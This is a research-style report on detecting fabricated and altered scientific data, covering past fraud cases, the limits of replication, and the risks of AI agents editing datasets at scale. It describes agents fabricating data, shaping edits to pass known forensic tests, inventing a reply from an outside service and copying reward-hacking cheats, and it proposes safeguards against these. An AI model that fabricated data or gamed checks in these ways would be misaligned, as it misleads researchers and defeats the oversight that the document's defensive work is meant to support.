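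Wertenbroch, who apparently never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and requested the retraction. Ariely said the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). No inquiry has established who altered the data. The journal's editor said the failed replication alone would not have justified an investigation, so the paper might not have been retracted without the files Hyndman kept.

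### Signals and delays

| Case | What gave it away | Data needed | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii | Side effects and patient groups too alike | Published tables | Other anaesthetists | 12 years from first published warning to findings |
| Schön | Identical noise in different graphs | Published graphs | Two outside physicists, after an inside tip | About 4 years from the earliest misconduct |
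| Stapel | Data that only he had collected, and results too good to believe | His datasets and knowledge of how he worked | Three junior colleagues | Years, with several earlier warnings |
| LaCour | Response rate nobody could match, then answers resembling an older survey | Posted dataset and a call to the survey company | Two graduate students | 5 months from publication |
| Surgisphere | More deaths than the official count | Published tables and national statistics | Doctors, statisticians and journalists | 13 days from publication |
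| Honesty paper, car study | Evenly spread mileages and two fonts | Original spreadsheet | Anonymous researchers | 9 years from publication |
| Honesty paper, puzzle study | Rows out of sequence, then the calculation order | Original spreadsheet with its formulas | Data Colada and anonymous researchers | 9 years to the complaint, 11 to the public analysis |
| Deadlines paper | Failed replication, repeated values and missing relationships | Original spreadsheets | Hyndman, Bisin and Data Colada | 24 years from publication, 20 from the release of the files |

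Raw data made most of these cases much easier to settle. Nobody could have seen the two fonts or the calculation order in a printed table. Surgisphere's refusal to share its data was a warning sign, but it also left the main question open.

The altered data often contained copies of other data. Schön reused curves, someone duplicated customers in the insurance data, and LaCour's survey answers resembled those from another survey. Copying is an easy way to get realistic numbers, but others can detect it by finding the original.

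People close to the work often saw the problem first. Some risked their careers by speaking up, which is why the researchers who examined the insurance data stayed anonymous. Broockman has said colleagues advised him to keep his doubts about LaCour's study to himself. When BuzzFeed News asked Ariely about the insurance data in 2021, he said that in science "things fix themselves". The Data Colada team objected that correction should not depend on a few frightened whistleblowers and bloggers.

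Few papers get the attention that helped expose Surgisphere so quickly. Its paper affected the treatment of patients around the world within days, so thousands of experts had a reason to read the tables closely, and Australia published a death count they could check the tables against.

### The frauds that nobody caught

These cases are a poor guide to fraud in general, because careful fabricators are less likely to be caught. Suppose 100 people fabricate data carelessly and 100 do it carefully, and that half of the careless group are caught but only 5% of the careful group. Of the 55 people caught, 50 would be careless, or 91%. The real detection rates are unknown. In surveys that Daniele Fanelli pooled in 2009, about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, which suggests that most cases are never discovered.

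The delays have a similar bias. A fraud committed in 2002 that takes 50 years to expose cannot be in the table yet, so the true average delay is longer than these cases suggest.

### Which of these signs an agent would leave

An agent has little reason to copy rows, because it can write a script that generates as many new ones as it needs. If the script draws both groups of patients from the same distribution, the groups will differ about as much as chance predicts, so the pattern in Fujii's data would not appear. However, programmers often fix the random seed so that a script gives the same result each time it runs. Two datasets from the same script and seed could have identical noise, as Schön's graphs did. An investigator who has the agent's code can check whether it reused a seed.

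The spreadsheet traces are less likely to survive when agents handle the files. Agents usually write tables with code, which gives every cell the same font, and openpyxl, a common Python library for Excel files, does not save the calculation order. An agent that used openpyxl to fix a typing error in an old spreadsheet and saved it under the same name would erase that evidence, even if it wasn't trying to hide anything. Laboratories should therefore keep the original file and give agents a copy.

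A check like the call to the survey company would work just as well against an agent. In Yang and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3.5 invented a reply from an online AI service, which would have had no record of the request. As with Surgisphere, if an agent reports data from a source that nobody else can open, readers should treat the result as unsupported until someone can.

The decisive evidence in Harvard's comparison was a copy of the data in an old email, which a research assistant had made before the disputed changes. When an agent works alone, there is no assistant to keep such a copy and no junior colleague to become suspicious. An automated laboratory therefore has to make the copy deliberately and keep it out of the agent's reach.

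System logs are probably the most useful substitute for a human witness. The dispute over Gino's file shows why it helps to have separate programs keep them, because the expert's argument depends on two dates that don't match. An agent with administrator rights might change such dates to match, so the platform still needs to send its log elsewhere during the run.

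## Replication and reanalysis as detectors

The editor who retracted the deadlines paper said that a failed replication alone would not have justified an investigation. Replications can fail for many reasons besides tampering, and a false result can still replicate. A second team can detect different problems depending on whether it repeats the calculation, the analysis or the measurement.

### Three kinds of check

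*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), from the Institute for Replication, a research network that organises such checks, distinguishes three properties. A result is computationally reproducible if others can obtain it again from the original data and methods, robust if it holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if new data also support it.

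Suppose someone changed a pesticide reading in a laboratory's data table from 4.2 to 2.4 before the laboratory calculated the river's average. Rerunning the laboratory's code will reproduce the false average exactly. An analyst who writes new code will also start from 2.4, so only a new measurement avoids the altered table.

| What someone did | Would rerunning the code reveal it? | Would a fresh analysis of the same data? | Would new data? |
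|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a number in the paper | Yes | Usually | Only if the change was large |
| Changed the code to favour a result | Only if someone also reads the code | Often | Only if the change was large |
| Changed the data before the analysis | No | Only if the data look odd | Only if the change was large |
| Changed the stored data after publication | Yes, if it affects a published number | Usually, if it affects a published number | No, because new data do not involve the stored file |
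| Invented the whole dataset | No | Only if the data look odd | Only if the claimed effect is absent or much smaller |

An invented result can also pass all three checks. Someone who knows a field well can correctly guess that an effect exists, make up data to show it, and see honest researchers confirm it later.

### How small a change a replication can detect

Researchers often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and someone alters the data so that the paper reports 0.3. The number of people a new study needs in each group to tell the two apart is

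$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(d_{\text{published}} - d_{\text{true}})^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means it would detect the difference in four out of five attempts.

| True effect | Published effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 393 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1,570 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 6,280 |

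A modest replication study can expose a wholly fabricated effect, but detecting that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations was exaggerated to 0.3 takes more than 3,000 participants in total.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the published 0.3 as exact. If the original study had 100 people per group, chance alone would typically move its result by about 0.14, more than the alteration did. Even a replication of unlimited size would then have only about an 11% chance of finding a significant difference between the two studies.

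### Replication in the social sciences

SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Some teams ran new experiments or surveys, and others found existing data that the original authors had not used. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of papers. The success rate was similar for new data (47.8%) and existing data (51.4%), but it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success.

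The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, that is roughly a drop from 0.5 to 0.2 standard deviations in the difference between their averages. Some decline is normal when researchers replicate only positive results, because chance has exaggerated some of them. A result altered from 0.2 to 0.3 would be hard to notice among unaltered results that shrink by this much.

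The median replication had 545 participants, compared with 206 in the original studies. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations and tampering had changed the published result to 0.3, a replication with 545 people in two equal groups would have about a 65% chance of finding a significant effect. Most researchers would then say that the altered result had replicated. The same replication would have only about a 21% chance of showing that 0.3 was too high.

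### Reruns and reanalyses by people

SCORE also checked whether published numbers followed from the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues sampled 600 papers for *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) and could get the authors' data for only 24% of them. They assessed 143 papers, including some whose datasets they had to rebuild from the original sources. Of these, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, generally within 15% of the published effect. The team could therefore confirm the numbers, even approximately, for only 105 of the 600 papers.

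Reproduction succeeded more often when analysts had the original data and code. According to the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, Miske and colleagues reproduced about 88% of papers at least approximately when they had both, 73% when they had only the data, and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset.

The Institute for Replication examined 110 recent articles from 12 leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. Its teams could reproduce the results of 85%. When they changed the analyses in reasonable ways, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. They also found coding errors, including large-scale duplication of observations and mislabelled treatments, in about a quarter of the studies. The sample was not random, and the 85% figure is probably optimistic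 because the articles came from strict journals.

Only about 30% of those articles came with raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, teams started from data the authors had already processed, and could not have detected a change made during cleaning. In psychology, *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles from that journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data. Most of the failures probably reflect poor documentation, but an undocumented cleaning step also makes an alteration easier to hide.

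### Replication in Brazilian laboratories

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated laboratory experiments on cells and rodents (*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 2026). It planned to have three laboratories repeat each experiment without knowing the original result. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications, and a committee that could not see the outcomes accepted 90 of them, covering 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

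Repeating an experiment in several laboratories helps locate the problem. If three laboratories agree with each other but not with the paper, the published result is probably at fault. If they also disagree with each other, the method may be hard to carry out consistently. On average, the replications were closer to one another than to the original, which suggests that some of the problem lay in the published experiments. But only nine experiments had three valid replications, and laboratories departed from the agreed protocol in 95% of attempts.

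The original measurements also varied less than the replication measurements in 33 of the 45 experiments. This might look suspicious, because fabricated data can be too uniform, but the Initiative suggests several other explanations, such as authors removing outliers or mislabelling error bars, or the replicating laboratories having less control over their measurements.

### Why a failure rarely points to fraud

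A replication can fail by chance, because the new team made a mistake, or because the setting has changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and either choice could change the result. Tyner and colleagues conclude that one failed replication does not justify calling the original research wrong.

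Honest findings also fail to replicate so often that their failures outnumber those caused by fabrication. Suppose 20 of 1,000 findings rest on fabricated data, and all 20 fail to replicate, along with half of the 980 honest findings. Fabrication then accounts for only 20 of the 510 failures, or about 4%.

A failed replication is useful mainly as a reason to look at the records, as it was in LaCour's case. If one researcher's studies repeatedly fail to replicate while colleagues' similar studies hold up, that would be another good reason to ask for raw files.

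### Agents that reproduce papers

In 2025 AI agents were poor at assessing reproducibility. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) had three agents rate the reproducibility of social science papers on a four-point scale. The best was right 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Agents now do much better when authors supply data and code. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026), agents searched authors' files for the dataset and code behind each published estimate. The code reproduced the printed value exactly in 279 of 301 cases. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to test how sensitive the results of ten management papers were to other choices of analysis. Each paper took two to five hours and cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56. The researchers had chosen papers whose main result they could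 reproduce, so the study does not give a success rate. It does show how little time and money the work now takes. The Institute for Replication's teams had spent an average of 13 working days on each paper.

Agents still struggle to replicate papers without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the strongest models exactly matched a little over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on 100 machine-learning papers, and one agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 27. It succeeded with 14 of the 34 papers in the "run" category but only four of the 33 it had to reimplement. Training models specifically for replication may help. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) reports that a fairly small model trained this way outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen in training.

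Agents can also check a whole literature. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated check on 4,452 sets of data and code from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A check that flags this many papers cannot pick out the few that might contain false data.

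In the same project, Schwartz and colleagues tested the effect of removing a single unit from the data in 1,908 articles, and in 963 of them this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Someone who wanted to change one of those estimates might therefore need to alter very few records.

A Chinese news report by 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, describes a company's audit of papers presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Agents could reproduce more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and more than 80% in only eight. Some failures had innocent causes, as when four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available. But one paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released model had 6.31% trained. Readers could not have found this mismatch from the paper alone.

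In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) estimate that the share of errors in policy research caught by the best AI models rose from about 30% to 99% in the 18 months to July 2026. The 99% figure is for sensitivity only, and the researchers used a different model when they measured how often flags were correct. A high score on this test is also weak evidence that a model can detect tampering, because a paper that correctly analyses altered data may contain no error of the kind these models look for.

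### What cheap reanalysis changes

An agent could check all 4,452 economics articles for about $250,000, or $56 each. Human teams would need about 58,000 working days, at 13 days per article. A journal could therefore have an agent rerun every paper before publication, which would make it much harder to print a number that the authors' files contradict. An agent that sees the published number may try different analyses until one matches, so the journal should withhold the number until the agent has finished.

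A repository could also repeat the same run every year. If the output changed, someone might have edited the data or the code since the last run, although a software update could also change the output. Unlike a fixity check, the rerun would show whether the change affected a published result.

Agents can sometimes rebuild a paper's dataset from its original source instead of relying on the authors' copy. Schwartz and colleagues cite work by Muravyev, who used AI to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance papers from the underlying databases and then tested 1,005 of them on later data. If an author had altered a copy of the stock prices, rebuilding the dataset could reveal the change. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the researchers could do this for one of the ten papers, using public records.

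Comparing data with their source works only when someone other than the author holds the source, but most laboratory measurements exist only in the laboratory's own files. If a table gives 2.4 and the instrument measured 4.2, reanalysing the table cannot reveal the discrepancy, however many agents do it, so a person or a machine eventually has to repeat the measurement.

### Checks that do not repeat the study

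A new measurement does not have to repeat the whole study. The river laboratory could freeze half of each water sample, and another laboratory could later test the frozen half on a different instrument. This is better than sampling the river again, because the concentration in the river may have changed.

Related data can help too. Suppose the river carries 10 cubic metres of water per second past the laboratory's station, and a clean tributary then adds 2 more. With 4.2 micrograms per litre upstream, the concentration after the tributary should be

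$$\frac{10 \times 4.2 + 2 \times 0}{10 + 2} = 3.5$$

If the altered table's upstream pesticide value of 2.4 were correct, the downstream value should be 2.0. A downstream measurement of 3.5 would contradict the table unless more pesticide had entered the river between the two stations, because pesticide cannot appear from nowhere. The comparison shows that the records conflict, but someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

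In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, and physicists checked the claim using both a second instrument and a physical constraint. OPERA's team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got nearly the same answer, because the fault was in its timing system, mainly a badly connected fibre-optic cable. A neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, then timed neutrinos from the same beam and found no early arrival. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had also calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way, and ICARUS saw no such loss.

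### When two sources are independent

OPERA's second measurement added little because it used the same faulty cable as the first. Two sources are independent, for this purpose, if no single fault or person could make both wrong in the same way. Two chromatographs that use the same calibration solution are not fully independent, and neither are two climate datasets built from the same weather stations. LIGO's investigators could rely on comparing many channels because a forger would have had to alter each one separately.

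Suppose each of two checks misses an altered value 10% of the time. If they are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation *r*, the chance is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.1^2 + r \times 0.1 \times 0.9$$

With a correlation of 0.5 this comes to 5.5%, more than five times as high.

Research agents can share faults in the same way. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two AI runs that reached the same central result in economic theory without seeing each other's work. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the paper does not treat them as fully independent. Using models from different companies would help, but if they all read the same altered file, their agreement would not show that the file is accurate. Comparing suspect data with other datasets was among the most useful checks for the research agents that encountered poisoned data, but this too works only if the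 other datasets did not come from the same source.

A laboratory can plan for replication when it collects the data. For example, after a team submits its readings of river water samples, the laboratory could pick one sample in 20 at random and send those to an outside laboratory to be measured again. This would catch a faulty calibration or widespread fabrication, but a single altered reading would have only a 5% chance of being checked.

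## What changes when agents can edit data at scale

An agent can alter a hundred readings as easily as one, and in a large dataset a hundred may be enough to change the conclusion. It can also make thousands of legitimate edits in the same hour, so the people checking its work have far more to look through.

### One edit and five defences

Suppose a repository holds measurements of how much a pesticide level changed over a year at 10,000 river sites, scaled so that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Chance alone would typically move the mean of that many values by 0.01, its standard error. An agent raises 100 of the values, or 1%, by 2:

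$$\text{mean} = 0.01 \times 2 = 0.02 \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 2^2} \approx 1.02$$

The mean is now two standard errors above zero, or 1.96 after allowing for the slightly larger spread. That just passes the usual 5% threshold, so an analyst who would have reported no change now reports a rise.

The share of values that someone has to change to produce a statistically significant effect falls as a dataset grows. With a million values, raising 0.1% of them by 2 would be enough. Readers who also check the size of the effect have some protection, because a rise of 0.02 standard deviations is too small to matter for most purposes.

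| Defence | If the edit came after deposit | If the edit came before deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash computed at deposit and stored elsewhere | Does not match, but gives no clue to which values changed | Matches |
| Outside copy made at deposit | Identifies all 100 values and gives the originals | Contains the same false values |
| Log that the agent cannot edit | Shows the account, the time and the change | Shows the change only if logging began in the laboratory |
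| Forensic test | Weak signs at most | Weak signs at most |
| Replication at 10,000 new sites | Probably no significant rise | Probably no significant rise |

A forensic test has little evidence to use in either case. The wider spread and slight lopsidedness would each be about three standard errors from the expected value if the examiner knew that the true values followed a perfect bell curve with a standard deviation of exactly 1, but real measurements rarely follow a known curve that closely.

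The replication is also hard to interpret. A survey of 10,000 new sites would miss a real rise of 0.02 almost half the time and would have only about a 29% chance of differing significantly from the altered result. Remeasuring the original samples works much better. If the laboratory had frozen its water samples and an outside laboratory tested those from 500 randomly chosen sites, the test would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of the 100 altered readings. A gap of two standard deviations between the recorded and remeasured values would be hard to explain as measurement error, whether the edit came before or after deposit.

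### Edits shaped to pass known tests

The agent in this example picked its 100 values at random. If it had instead raised readings near −1 to near +1, the spread would have stayed at 1, because both are equally far from zero, and the lopsidedness would have shrunk to a level that often occurs by chance. An agent can also run the published forensic tests on its own output and adjust the data until it passes. Given detailed instructions, GPT-4o avoided most signs of fabrication in the trials it invented.

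An agent can make many small changes instead of a few large ones. Adding 0.02 to all 10,000 values in a dataset raises the mean by 0.02 and leaves the spread unchanged. Remeasuring 500 samples would then be much less useful, because each value would be off by less than most instruments' error, and a small average difference could come from calibration differences between the original laboratory and the one remeasuring. Comparing the dataset with an outside copy would show that every value had changed, but an honest recalibration would look the same.

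Someone who has both versions can still measure how the edits changed the result, and the editor can't hide that effect without defeating the purpose of the edits. Mixing 100 increases of 3 with 100 decreases of 1 would make increases and decreases equally common, but the mean would still move by 0.02. A repository could therefore recompute a dataset's main published results before and after each batch of edits, and examine most closely the batches that push a result across a threshold. This would miss edits aimed at unpublished analyses.

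### Ten false edits among 100,000

Large batches of legitimate corrections are already normal. *Ruby* (2026), a paper on predicting how strongly drugs act, describes an audit of about 2.5 million records from ChEMBL and BindingDB, two databases of measurements on drug-like compounds. The audit compared records with the original papers and patents and marked 52,575 for correction. In one case, both databases had assigned the results for 885 compounds to flap endonuclease 1, but the patent reported tests on a different protein called FLAP. Such corrections improve the data, but ten false changes among 52,575 would be very hard to spot.

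Suppose agents make 100,000 edits a day, ten of them false, and a checker catches 80% of the false edits and wrongly flags 1% of the accurate ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and eight correct ones, so one alarm in 126 would be right. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 84 hours a day, or the work of ten or eleven people.

Reducing the number of edits that need judgement helps more than slightly improving the checker. If 99,000 of the edits come from approved scripts, a program can rerun those scripts and confirm that the output matches exactly. If the other 1,000 include all ten false edits, the checker will raise about ten false alarms and eight correct ones. Someone still has to read each script before approving it, because rerunning a script would reproduce any false change written into it.

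### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker with the same error rates would also cut the false alarms to about ten a day, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this assumption with nine models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then *k* models are worth

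$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. At that correlation, no number of additional models would be worth more than 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, about 0.21, among ten open-weight models, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent models. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. With correlations in this range, two checkers would jointly raise about 210 to 400 false alarms a day, instead of the ten expected if their errors were independent. Both studies used language tasks, so the figures for checking data could be quite different.

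Adding a different kind of check may be better than adding another model. *PaperAnchor* (2026) compared AI auditors with a program that recalculates a paper's numbers from the raw files. People recalculated 122 entries by hand and found 16 errors. The program caught 14 of them, including two that both AI auditors had called correct.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a workspace may also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6-Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code to suit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish.

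When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After an accepted cheat entered the team's shared record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still read the code, and 59 of 172 (34%) then cheated too. The reviewer was the same model as the agents, so a model can catch cheating by other copies of itself, at least when the cheat is plain in the code. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would help, but proposes such a test.

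Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on a second problem, but cheating did carry over when an agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

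Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to agents that edit data. The closest equivalent would be a faulty validation rule, such as one that rejects genuine high readings from a river sensor. If one agent lowered the readings to pass and the shared log showed its file as accepted, other agents might well do the same.

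### Correction is already slow

Journals have not kept up with fake references, a much simpler problem than edited data. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, who scanned 2.5 million papers and verified 97.1 million references. They found 4,046 references to publications that do not exist, in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

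About 91% of the automated system's flags were correct. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, and the system skipped references without a PubMed identifier, so the true number is probably higher. The researchers also could not determine the cause. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out that the sharpest increase came in mid-2024, which fits the spread of AI writing tools. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts and authorship, may also have contributed.

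Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected, which leaves about 45 that had. A reference to a paper that does not exist is among the easiest errors to confirm, so journals that leave such references uncorrected are unlikely to deal quickly with a disputed change to a dataset.

Papers that use real data are also increasing faster than people can check them. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers based on 36 health datasets and compared the counts with a forecast from the 2014–2022 trend. For nine datasets, the number of papers exceeded the forecast. Those nine were used in 23,005 papers in 2025, about three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. The titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of health statistics, the share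 with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

The excess is the number of papers above a forecast, not the number of bad papers, and some of it must be honest work that AI tools made quicker. In *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, Barnett and Spick (2026) estimate that mass-produced papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one for some datasets. That is possible for CDC WONDER, where the number of papers grew 17-fold in three years, but across all nine datasets the excess is only about half of all papers.

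*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers. The model flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers. It was 91% accurate on test sets in which half the papers came from suspected mills. If it wrongly flagged even 5% of genuine papers, about half of its flags would be false. The genuine papers it was given as examples came largely from leading journals and Nordic countries, so it may partly be detecting ordinary writing from elsewhere. The researchers treat a flag as a statistical signal, not a finding of misconduct.

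Publishers are often slow to respond, even when readers report a problem with specific evidence. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* found "inordinate delays" and reported that many investigations never took place. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* classified 243 of 608 studies of one kind of brain haemorrhage as problematic and reported low rates of correction by publishers.

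Honest researchers now also have a backlog of agent-written work to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had written more than the two researchers expect to review in several months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

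### How well AI finds errors

Agents can also search the literature for mistakes. Nature's *AI agents sniff out decades-old errors in scientific literature* reports that agents have found wrong boiling points that had gone unnoticed for decades. Several teams have measured how often such tools are right.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-5-based checker for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It reported at least one error in 99.2% of the papers, but most of the errors were minor. To estimate how many errors the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers.

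Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, so how many errors a journal catches depends heavily on which model it chooses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and found that the systems had the most trouble noticing omissions.

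*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) examined 112 values that its automated system had extracted from three papers on crystals. All had passed a strict filter, but about a quarter were still defective. Simple further checks that needed no reference data caught most of the defective values.

| Source | Errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% of 90 planted | 263 of 316 (83%) |
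| Zubeldia and colleagues, best reviewer in each field | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | Not directly comparable: false-positive rates were below 10% for most systems |
| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | 93 of 100, by at least one system | Not measured |
| *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* | 21 of 30 defective values | 21 of 29 (72%) |

These rates are useful to an author who wants a list of things to recheck. They are much less useful for detecting tampering, because a paper based on the altered river table would correctly report a mean of 0.02.

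AI can also read logs much faster than people, as Hugging Face's agents did after the July intrusion. The gain in accuracy is less certain. In the small trial by Queen and colleagues, the people without an AI auditor were told not to use any AI tools, so the trial cannot separate the value of the logs from the value of having an AI model to read them.

### Fraud-finders and fabricators

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports an encouraging result: Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers that were later corrected or retracted. One automated check per submission could have caught most of those errors before publication. However, they were mistakes in equations and proofs that their authors had not tried to hide from a checker.

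Schneider (2026), in *How AI will end science fraud*, expects AI to help both the people who fake data and the people who try to catch them. It can generate flawless raw data, so chemists no longer need to stitch together fake spectra, but it can also find tiny duplications in spectra that look genuine. Barnett and Spick expect every new safeguard to prompt a countermeasure. They have shown that an AI system can produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, and they think this cycle will continue until institutions stop rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

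A careful fabricator probably has the advantage with new data, even as detectors improve, because anyone can run a public detector on a dataset before submitting it. Fraud-finders have the advantage with old data if archives have kept the files unchanged, because someone who faked a spectrum in 2015 cannot go back and remove a duplication that only a 2026 model can find. Data faked today can likewise be checked with detectors built later.

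Hashes and outside copies mostly remain effective as agents get better at fabricating data. A more capable model can write more convincing numbers, but that does not help it match a SHA-256 hash that someone else already holds.

### Open data and controlled access

Several publishers have responded to the surge of formulaic papers by refusing work based on open health datasets. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) argues for controlling access to the data instead. Its example is UK Biobank, a large British health database, where researchers must apply for access, state their aims publicly and quote an application number in their papers.

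These controls only work if someone enforces them. Maupin and colleagues checked 321 papers that used UK Biobank data and found that 7% had no valid application number and 25% had drifted substantially from the stated aims. The share that had drifted rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. The study focused on topics already known for formulaic papers, so these figures don't describe UK Biobank research in general. Barnett and Spick suggest making researchers register a protocol before they receive data, but admit that a paper mill could register thousands of protocols.

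Open data have also been one of the best ways to catch fraud. Outsiders could examine LaCour's survey and the car-mileage study because the files were public. An approval process might have turned away the graduate students and anonymous researchers who did that work.

Write access to a dataset matters more for tampering than read access. A repository can let anyone download a file while allowing almost nobody to change it. Restricting read access would make it harder to publish a poisoned copy of a real dataset, but it would also leave readers with fewer genuine copies to compare it with. Publishing a hash of the original is simpler and lets anyone check a copy without restricting access.

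### Rules for agents that edit data

An agent that cleans data only needs to read the original file and save a new one. Without permission to overwrite the original, the agent in the river example could still produce a table with 100 false values, but the true values would remain in the original file. Narrow permissions are less useful if they never expire. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found working credentials in a public dataset, and credentials that lasted an hour or covered a single repository would have given them much less access.

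A second approver cannot read 100,000 edits a day, but can approve a script or a batch from a one-page summary of how many values changed, in which direction, and how the main results changed. The approver would be unlikely to overlook 100 increases of exactly 2 and no decreases. *PaperAnchor* concludes that audits must be blind, so an AI approver should recalculate the numbers without seeing the editor's verdict. People who approve hundreds of routine batches will stop reading them carefully, so it makes sense to require approval only for edits that change raw values or a published result.

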